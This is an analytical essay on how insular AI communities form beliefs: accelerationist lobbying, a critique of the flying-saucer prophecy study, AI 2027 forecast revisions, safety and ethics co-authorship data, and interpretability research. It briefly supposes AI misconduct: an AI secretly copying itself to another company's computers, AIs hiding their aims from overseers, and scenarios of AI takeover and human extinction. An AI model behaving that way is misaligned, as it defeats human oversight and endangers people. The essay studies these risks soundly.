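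However, Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Trump's new "super intelligence" task force had to reconcile deeply divided factions in the Cabinet. It is also hard to say how much of this policy came from effective accelerationism. Technology investors opposed regulation long before 2022 and would have lobbied against AI laws without the movement, though it may have made their position more fashionable among engineers.

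Money went into elections too. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and the company's investors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) lists Andreessen Horowitz among the backers of committees trying to block state AI laws. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million.

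Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. He lost in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), though he said the spending had "served to elevate the issue of AI".

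The committees then became more careful. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the public had turned against AI. The committees' biggest bet of the general election lost, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races called. Her count combines AI committees with cryptocurrency ones, which spent far more, so it is weak evidence about AI money alone. But investors who wanted acceleration evidently couldn't count on voters to support it.

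### When a belief pays

Verdon sells AI hardware and Andreessen invests in AI companies, so both could profit if more people shared their views. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White remarks that Silicon Valley's philosophies all seem to favor whatever makes their adherents rich. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, alleges more specifically that Sacks steered federal policy to benefit an industry in which he had extensive investments. In 2025, Sacks's spokeswoman had rejected similar claims of a conflict of interest as false.

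Financial interest can't be the whole explanation. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also stood to gain from AI, and in 2023 they signed a statement warning that it could cause human extinction. White thinks such warnings also benefit the companies, because they draw attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms. But if optimism and alarm are both profitable, profit doesn't explain why executives choose one over the other. Many ordinary posters who used the label had no AI company to promote.

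Investors can come to agree without anyone being insincere. Those who doubted AI invested elsewhere, while those who believed in it bought early and in many cases became much richer. The believers now have more money to invest in founders, and a founder who wants $20 million from them has little reason to dwell on what could go wrong. Unlike the staff at Leverage, these people meet customers, engineers and politicians all the time. They are insular mainly in that so many of the people whose judgment they rely on have made the same bet.

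Andreessen would reply that markets punish mistakes, and they do punish some. An investor soon finds out whether customers will pay for a product, but harm to people who never bought it may not affect the company's accounts. Nobody can collect on a bet that AI will kill everyone, so market prices may barely reflect that possibility even when investors are well informed.

The movement's habits of argument make its errors harder to correct. Bayeslord said that the founders were too busy to write 50,000-word replies to LessWrong, so they simply posted their principles. He found that being hard to pin down left critics less to attack, but it also left them less to correct. MIRI hid its research, whereas the accelerationists argued in public but often left out the steps that someone could check. Andreessen attributes opponents' views to resentment, and *David Sacks paints AI panic as political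 ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks described the alarm over AI as a political ploy. Some critics may well be resentful or calculating, but their arguments could still be right, and readers who dismiss those arguments because of the critics' motives won't find out.

Several questions that matter to the accelerationists' case get little attention as a result. One is how much of the stagnation since the 1970s came from caution rather than other causes, such as the easiest discoveries having already been made. Another concerns wages. Andreessen writes that comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. The principle implies that people will still have something worth trading even if machines are better at everything, but not that they will earn enough to live on.

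Verdon and bayeslord have repeatedly said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord called "reliability engineering". That term covers fixing a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but it is less clear whether it covers an AI that works reliably toward something its makers didn't intend, or the question of whether to build a particular system at all. There is little evidence that accelerationists have stopped anyone from studying these things. The movement doesn't award grants or review papers, so its main means of discouraging researchers is mockery, though investors who share its outlook can also decline to fund them.

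## Predictions that miss: the 1954 flying-saucer group and forecasts about AI

Accelerationists and safety advocates both make claims about the near future, and people can now check some of the earlier ones. Critics who compare AI communities to doomsday groups often assume that believers cling harder to a prediction after it fails. That idea comes largely from one book about a small group near Chicago that expected flying saucers to rescue them from a flood.

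### What happened in Oak Park

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the suburb of Oak Park, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and spacecraft would collect her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health center, and his wife, Lillian. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

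*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that members had done little recruiting before the date and had turned most reporters away. After no saucer came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and members began contacting the press themselves. The book argues that people who have sacrificed a lot for a belief, and who have fellow believers around them, can't bear to give it up, and that winning converts reassures them that they were right. Festinger used the case to introduce his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they believe conflicts with what they see.

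Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, went through Festinger's newly unsealed papers and disputes nearly every step of this story. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), he argues that the recruiting began before the prophecy failed. In the spring of 1954, Martin was already writing down instructions to "spread the news". In September, the magazine *Roundhouse* printed Charles Laughead's August warning letter, including his plans for a book of Martin's teachings, although the psychologists wrote that apparently nobody had published it. Three days before the expected flood, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

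The psychologists also treated similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her cemetery plots, and they counted this as part of a quiet period. On December 18, she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, and they used this to illustrate the group's recruiting technique. They could say the sergeant's visit followed a disappointment, because an earlier saucer pickup had failed by then, but the predicted flood was still three days away.

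Kelly finds no good evidence that anyone held on to the prediction for long. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. The group dissolved, and the 24 volumes of her teachings that later followers compiled contain no defense of the prophecy. Festinger's accounts also conflict on how committed the members were. The 1956 book describes only eight of the 33 people at the Michigan meetings as heavily committed, but a year later he wrote that the group's 25 to 30 members "believed completely".

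The observers took an active part in the group. They made up about a third of its members, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as a spiritual authority, and Riecken wrote that he could probably have taken over the movement. When the saucers failed to appear, he belittled Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. After Laughead gave a long speech about keeping faith, Riecken went back in and declared that his faith had returned. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the canceled flood, so a researcher had helped produce the best evidence that belief had survived.

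Another observer, Liz Williams, faked messages from extraterrestrials. When a psychologist came to check on the Laugheads' children, Williams, who was looking after them, told her to stop investigating.

Kelly alleges that the three psychologists knew their central claims were false. All three are dead and can't respond to the allegation. Their notes are strong evidence that they interfered, but weaker evidence that they lied, because researchers who badly want a theory to be true can sincerely misread events.

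### Do groups survive a failed prophecy?

Many scholars of new religious movements had already dropped the claim about recruiting but kept the claim about survival. In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, Melton (1985) noted that other researchers had failed to replicate Festinger's result. He still thought that groups usually outlast a failed prophecy, because the prediction is only one part of a larger set of beliefs and friendships. Members typically decide that the event happened invisibly. For example, the Universal Link, a movement that began in England, expected a visible revelation involving atomic energy by Christmas 1967. A year later, one of its American leaders was describing a great outpouring of spiritual energy. In a 1999 review, Lorne Dawson agreed that many groups survive.

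Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replies that this literature suffers from survivorship bias. Suppose 100 groups predict the end of the world and 20 of them survive the failure. Thirty years later, a scholar can find all 20 survivors, because they still have members and newsletters, but only five of the 80 that collapsed. The scholar would calculate a survival rate of 80%, although the true rate was 20%.

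Kelly also rechecked the cases and says that, of five groups Melton had cited as survivors, two fell apart at once, one lost many of its members, and nobody can establish what happened to a fourth. Dawson had counted a Canadian group as a survivor, although his own source reported that it had ended. Kelly concludes that a failed prophecy usually ends the group, and that groups relying on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better than those relying on a leader's revelations. His conclusion also rests on published case studies, which are not a random sample.

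The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was rather narrow, since Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after 1954. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) had made a similar complaint about earlier critics, who judged Festinger's theory only by whether disappointed believers recruited others. Gulyas also thought the flaws in the study did less damage to the idea of cognitive dissonance than Kelly believes.

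Part of this dispute is about what counts as giving up. Charles Laughead said after the failure that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly reads this as backtracking, but it is also an example of the reinterpretation Melton described. Martin kept her worldview after abandoning the date. Melton's article opens with a message from her, dated 1985, warning of great winds, fires and floods.

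People who make predictions about AI can likewise withdraw a date and go on believing that AI will soon transform or destroy the world. This may be reasonable if the date was only a small part of their case. Outsiders need numbers with dates attached to find out whether events are changing these people's minds.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The best-documented forecast from the safety side is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland and two others. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before. In their scenario, companies fully automate coding in 2027 and reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, the AIs kill everyone by mid-2030.

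In January 2026 newspapers reported that the predicted date of an AI doomsday had moved later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The forecasters replied in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that such reports compared different things. They said 2027 had been the single most likely year, while the later figures were closer to midpoints, with even odds on either side. The midpoint can fall after the most likely year if long delays are possible. They admitted that they hadn't made their earlier midpoints prominent. A note explaining the difference on the scenario's website dates from November 2025, more than seven months after the scenario was published.

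The project has published its leading forecasters' midpoints for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's midpoint | Lifland's midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (in December) | 2050 (in July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
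| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Lifland is unusually frank about social influence on his forecasts, which few forecasters mention at all. In 2021 he discounted short forecasts because he thought people drawn to AI safety were a biased sample. That is a sensible worry about an insular field, but a year later he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests of AI. By mid-2024 his midpoint was 2035. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was partly because he had been spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. He may have deferred to them or heard better arguments from them, and his record doesn't show which.

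In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their project's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on what they could measure had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. They had expected the best AI to score 85 percent on a test of software repairs by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than they had predicted.

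Forecasters who grade their own predictions have some choice in how they do it. The evaluator METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. On this measure, progress was 1.04 times as fast as the project's corrected curve predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the originally published curve, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures.

By August, in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. They also listed misses. China had not merged its AI projects, as far as they knew, and a survey they had chosen to track public attention to AI showed no increase.

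Then the forecasts moved sharply the other way. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4 percent. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose on its own over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

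Martin's followers had nothing like this record, in which forecasters publish probabilities, admit errors and revise in both directions. But the forecasters name METR's report as the biggest single reason they changed their minds, so their judgments are not independent. METR was also unsure of the true speedup, and said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

Since August the forecasts have also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down, a reasonable condition that the forecasters stated in advance. But if companies or governments do slow it down and 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, nobody will know whether the forecast was right. Melton quotes an earlier scholar, Joseph Zygmunt, who noticed that disappointed groups often blame an outside force for upsetting the timetable. The forecasters could avoid suspicion of doing the same by saying beforehand how large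 a slowdown would excuse a missed forecast.

Accelerationists have made fewer predictions that critics can check. Andreessen promises abundance in his manifesto without saying when. Each year that people survive is consistent with Verdon's view that the risk of extinction is close to zero, but also with an estimate of 20 percent by 2100. The forecasts that events have tested so far are about how fast AI improves, and many skeptics have done worse on these than the people they doubted.

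### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, compared superforecasters and experts directly in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, of whom 80 were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions about world events, and 89 were experts, many of them in a particular danger such as AI or pandemics. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

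After four months of discussion, the typical AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the typical superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 percent.

Nobody can score those answers yet, but 38 shorter-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well on them overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores AI later achieved on three tests.

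| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The same advances in language models raised all three scores, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake rather than three. Either way, they were wrong about the subject on which they and the experts disagreed most. If the three results had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 43 that all three would happen, and the superforecasters' forecasts about 1 in 740.

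Forecasters have sometimes expected AI to improve faster than it did. In a survey about 2025 that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, people expected the top score on the software-repair test to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached 81. The same people underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. But much of the surprise since 2022 has been that AI improved sooner than most forecasters expected, whereas no saucer ever came for Martin. Fast progress doesn't establish that AI will be dangerous, since accelerationists expected it too. It does mean that safety advocates who kept their beliefs through these years weren't ignoring a string of failed predictions.

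The institute has since set up a panel that repeatedly surveys experts on AI, which should show who changes their mind and when. One of its questions offers slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey*, a post on the effective altruism forum, objects that respondents can't choose "none of these". Someone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes has to pick it anyway, and will appear to expect more progress than they do.

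### Why weeks of argument changed so little

In April and May 2023 the institute tried a more intensive method. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and asked them to work out why they disagreed, which psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. The worried participants were all experts in the field, while most of the skeptics were superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group went from about 25 percent to 20 percent, and the skeptics went from about 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. The institute reported these results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal version appeared as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

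If people disagreed mainly because each side heard only its own arguments, so much contact should have brought them closer. The result is some evidence against insularity as the main explanation, at least in its simplest form. But two months of discussion can't undo years of working among like-minded colleagues, and the participants went back to those colleagues afterward. The institute had also picked people who disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most.

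Some of the disagreement was about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some skeptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within a thousand years. Such a skeptic can accept most of the argument that powerful AI is dangerous and still think that it will arrive slowly or that people will have time to respond, so better arguments about a superintelligent machine's goals won't persuade them.

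Near-term events may not settle the disagreement either. A skeptic who expects AI to become very capable and remain under control won't be alarmed when an AI passes another exam, because both sides predicted that. To change the skeptic's mind, an event has to be much more likely if the worried side is right than if the skeptic is.

People's starting estimates matter as well. Suppose researchers catch an AI system secretly copying itself to another company's computers, and both sides agree that this is twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. Under the rules of probability, each side should double its odds of catastrophe. Someone who put the chance at 20 percent would move to 33 percent, and someone who put it at 0.12 percent would move to 0.24 percent. Both would have responded correctly to the same evidence, yet the gap between them would have grown from about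 20 percentage points to 33.

After four independent discoveries of this strength, the worried person would be at 80 percent and the skeptic at about 2 percent. The skeptic would need nearly eight in total to reach the 20 percent where the worried person started.

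## Alignment research: how closed the field is and what that does to its priorities

People who start from different beliefs can respond correctly to the same evidence and still reach very different conclusions. Researchers' starting beliefs also affect which experiments they run, and therefore what evidence exists. If most alignment researchers learned the subject from the same few writers and get their ideas from one another, they may all neglect the same questions.

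### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) was the first large attempt to measure the field's separation, and it examined how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. Ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI does now, such as face recognition that works worse on darker skin, while safety researchers worry more about losing control of future systems. Some ethicists think talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and some engineers find the ethicists' recommendations too vague to build into a product.

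Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held since 2020 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They labeled papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and those that matched both as mixed. They labeled each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers.

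Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of co-author ties linked authors in the same category. This share measures homophily, the tendency to work with people like oneself. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers.

The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a tie between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher counts once in the overall total but counts against each group separately. Suppose that out of 100 ties, 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each. Then 83 percent of all ties are within a group. Safety researchers take part in 64 ties, and 47 of those (73 percent) are with one another. Ethics researchers take part in 53, and 36 of those (68 percent) are with one another.

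These invented numbers include no mixed authors, yet they reproduce the published percentages almost exactly. In the actual data, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, or 51 percent, were mixed. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left them out or assigned each one to the nearer side, without saying which. If they left them out, the 83 percent figure covers fewer than half of those 4,564 authors and omits the people most likely to work across the divide.

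The mixed label is also loose. "Transparency" is an ethics keyword and "AI transparency" a safety keyword, so a paper could match both lists without its authors having worked with anyone new. Someone who writes many papers is more likely to use a word from each list. The 51 percent is therefore weak evidence that the two fields have merged.

Some of the separation would exist in any pair of fields. If the 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors had chosen co-authors at random, about half of the ties would have stayed within a category. People also tend to write papers with colleagues who know the same methods. Roytburg and Miller showed that the separation was greater than chance would produce. Finding out whether it is unusual would require the same analysis of two other neighboring specialties, such as computer vision and language processing.

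Roytburg and Miller also report in their abstract that 5 percent of papers carry more than 85 percent of the connections between safety and ethics. In their detailed results, the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors that link the two fields. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few prolific people hold most co-authorship networks together, so we can learn very little about safety and ethics in particular from this result.

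Chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9 percent of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled. They connect 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers, so two ethics researchers are slightly less likely to be connected this way than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher. Safety researchers therefore look more tightly knit than ethics researchers.

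These figures don't measure the community that grew up around LessWrong and effective altruism. The safety keywords include "AI robustness" and "adversarial testing", so many of the safety authors may be engineers with no connection to either. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and forum posts, where the most closely connected alignment researchers often publish. That group could be considerably more closed than the conference figures suggest.

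### Should the two fields merge?

Roytburg and Miller want shared tests, joint conference sessions and more mixed teams. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) call this premature because the two groups sometimes want opposite things. An ethics researcher may want chatbots to stop inventing facts, since people believe and repeat them. Someone worried about an AI takeover may object that this makes the AI more competent, and so more dangerous unless safeguards improve too.

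Adam Gleave, founder of the research organization FAR.AI, sees more overlap. He argues that stopping a model from saying toxic things is a good test of methods for controlling it, and that both groups want independent audits. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects serve both aims, including outside testing and the removal of harmful material from training data. The two sides therefore disagree about how often the aims conflict, which nobody has measured.

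Jha and colleagues recommend that conferences recruit separate reviewers for each kind of alignment work. Reviewers would understand the papers better, but each group would also review more of its own work. Jha and colleagues cite Roytburg and Miller's findings as evidence about citations, but that study deliberately counted co-authors instead. Researchers can read and learn from people they never write with, so the two fields may be less isolated intellectually than socially.

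### What researchers believe

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton studied the part of AI safety with roots in effective altruism. Princeton CITP lists online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions as the four sites of their research. These can reinforce one another. A student might read on a forum that AI could soon threaten humanity, find forecasts that make the danger seem close, enter an essay contest about it, and then get a research job through a career adviser who reads the same forum. Even if nobody pressures them, the student may get that far without a serious conversation with anyone who doubts the danger.

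*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes research standards, summarizes a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues. They described close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and they saw a risk that everyone would come to think alike. Jargon and reputation are also part of other fields, such as particle physics. Ethnography can show how ideas spread but not how many people hold them.

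McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found the field more split on important questions than an outsider might infer. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble the language models of the time, with some improvements, while four expected something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it.

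Some had different worries. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1 percent but saw about a 5 percent chance that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power. Alex Turner thought that an AI would take over only if a person told it to. Gillian Hadfield feared that people would stop trusting banks and courts once unreliable AIs helped run them, and that the economy would collapse as a result.

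McLean chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, which probably exaggerates the field's disagreements. But everyone McLean approached took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. The counts are also minimums. McLean didn't raise every topic with every person, so if seven people supported a view, the other ten didn't necessarily oppose it.

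Eight of the 17 respondents thought AI safety was too insular. They complained variously about its neglect of AI ethics, academia and the social sciences, its jargon, and its secrecy. Holly Elmore suspected the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists preferred to work with people who saw things their way. Four said too many people adopted the views of a few leaders, and Ole Jorgensen thought many were "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring." McLean had asked people for their own views, but that can't remove unconscious deference, since someone who has absorbed a belief without noticing will sincerely report it as their own.

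Opinions also seem to vary by place. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people familiar with Chinese AI research described widespread skepticism in China that AI would rapidly improve itself. Several people with European perspectives were also skeptical, and one doctoral student contrasted this with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset." If researchers with similar training reach different conclusions in different cities, the people around them may be influencing them. But the sample wasn't random, and people who already expect an intelligence explosion have good reason to move to San Francisco.

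*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 77 percent of the AI experts in its survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers, academics and people in industry largely agreed on this. Only 17 percent of respondents thought that safety work slows progress and wastes time. Insularity is therefore more likely to distort which dangers and remedies the field favors than to explain why people worry about AI at all.

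### Publishing on LessWrong instead of in journals

Many alignment researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer reports that prospective members of the Alignment Forum must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. A job in alignment isn't enough. The requirement keeps out spam and beginners' mistakes, but it also lets existing members judge what counts as good work. A critic who thinks their basic approach is wrong may find it harder to get in than someone who extends it.

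Alignment research became insular partly because universities weren't interested. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe." Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares their suspicion to what people feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion." A referee who thinks the whole problem is silly is unlikely to find specific mistakes in a proposed solution, so researchers who wanted detailed criticism had to get it from one another.

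A close field also moves quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. A forum post can get expert comments the same day. Trust also saves time in hiring. Alex Altair, recruiting for a small research team, said that considering someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years will find these advantages hard to give up.

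Journals and conferences might not catch as many errors as their defenders hope. Reviewing is difficult and unpaid, and so many reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT that a major machine learning conference has publicly condemned the practice. Most AI researchers, in safety and in other areas, now post their papers online before peer review. Gleave says people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference.

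The argument from neglect has weakened, though. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and applications to MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities in 2023 why they didn't publish in the usual places, they commonly said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy. Hostile referees were not a common answer. The first belief is hard to correct from inside the group, because its members haven't talked to the people who could disprove it.

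### How much fifty opinions are worth

Researchers rarely just repeat one another's judgments, but they may have read the same books, trained under the same mentors and learned from the same conversations. Statisticians describe this partial overlap with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if people's errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes exactly the same errors.

Imagine that *n* researchers each estimate something, such as the chance that a safety method will work, and that they are all equally accurate. If their errors are independent, averaging cancels many of them out, and the variance of the average (a measure of its typical error) is the variance of one person's estimate divided by *n*. If each pair of researchers has errors with correlation *r*, the shared part doesn't cancel. The variance is then larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The group's average is therefore only as accurate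 as the average of this many independent researchers:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 50 researchers and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. Dividing 50 by 15.7 gives about 3.2, so the 50 researchers are equivalent to about three independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 10 researchers | 50 researchers | 500 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
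| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Recruiting more people from the same background soon adds almost nothing. The formula approaches 1/*r* as the group grows, so if the researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a group of any size is worth at most 3.3 independent researchers. Growing from 50 people to 500 raises the total only from about 3.2 to 3.3. Adding five equally accurate outsiders with independent errors to the original 50 would raise it to about 8.2.

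Consulting outsiders works only if their opinions get enough weight. In a simple average of all 55 opinions, the 50 insiders dominate, and the result is only as informative as the opinions of about 3.8 independent researchers. A grantmaker who weights all opinions equally will therefore lose most of the benefit of consulting the outsiders.

The formula's correlation is between people's mistakes, and agreement alone doesn't show how large it is. Mathematicians, for example, agree about a theorem because they have all checked a sound proof. To estimate the correlation for alignment researchers, someone would have to collect many of their predictions, wait for the outcomes and check whether their mistakes coincided. Nobody has published such an estimate, so the 0.3 is only an illustration. Outsiders might also know less, which would make their independence less useful.

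### The rush into mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the numbers inside an AI model to work out how it reaches its answers. They compare this to recovering a program's readable source code from the version that runs on a computer. One of their successes was discovering "induction heads", components that help a language model continue a pattern. Given the sequence ABABA, an induction head finds the B that followed an earlier A and predicts another B.

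Interpretability, the study of an AI's internal workings, appeals to people who fear that an AI could hide its aims, because a good enough view of the inside might reveal a lie that the AI's behavior doesn't. Six of McLean's interviewees named it as the most promising research direction, more than named any other, though two opposed it. Evan Hubinger considered it the only way to rule out deception.

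*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that specialists in language processing were publishing studies of the insides of language models by 2016 and held a popular workshop on the subject in 2018. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" publicly in 2020, to distinguish his work on image recognition from a common method that highlights the pixels a model relies on. In 2021 he and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models but had little contact with the researchers already studying them.

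Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the newcomers often reinvented older methods and rediscovered older findings. Popular guides for beginners started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. In one common use, "mechanistic" came to describe a paper's authors and their social circle rather than their technique.

The older literature warned about probes, which are simple programs that learn to read some property from a model's internal numbers, such as whether a word is a noun. Researchers found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model's numbers. A probe's success therefore didn't prove that the model had learned anything, and careful researchers began to compare their results with simple baselines. Researchers who read only work from 2021 onward can easily miss this lesson and have to rediscover it.

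Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, so they have an interest in who gets the credit. They also acknowledge that discoveries such as induction heads excited their colleagues. By 2024 many of those colleagues were adopting the new label because students were looking for advisers and funders for researchers to support.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, criticized the whole approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). His main argument is that a leading model, which takes up terabytes, is too large to reduce to an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, he argues, nobody would need such a large model. A summary has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. He thinks AI researchers should study larger patterns, as meteorologists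 do when they forecast the weather without following every molecule.

Hendrycks also reviewed the record and found a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that a large model used for one task, but their explanation worked less well when they slightly changed the task's format. He said that the attention such research gets should depend on its results and not mainly on the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". He has a stake in the argument because he helped develop his preferred alternative, representation engineering, though that doesn't affect whether the failures he lists are real.

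DeepMind's own researchers supplied stronger evidence. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal activity as a small number of active features, ideally one for each concept. The team judged its progress by how accurately the features reconstructed the original activity. It admits in *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* that it didn't know how to interpret that score, because nobody could say how much error was acceptable. When the team tried the features on practical problems, the results were often poor. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built on the features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false.

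DeepMind cut back this work in March 2025. At the end of November, the team went further and gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a talk the next day. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says the team now chooses practical tests on current models and uses whatever method works, starting with the simplest.

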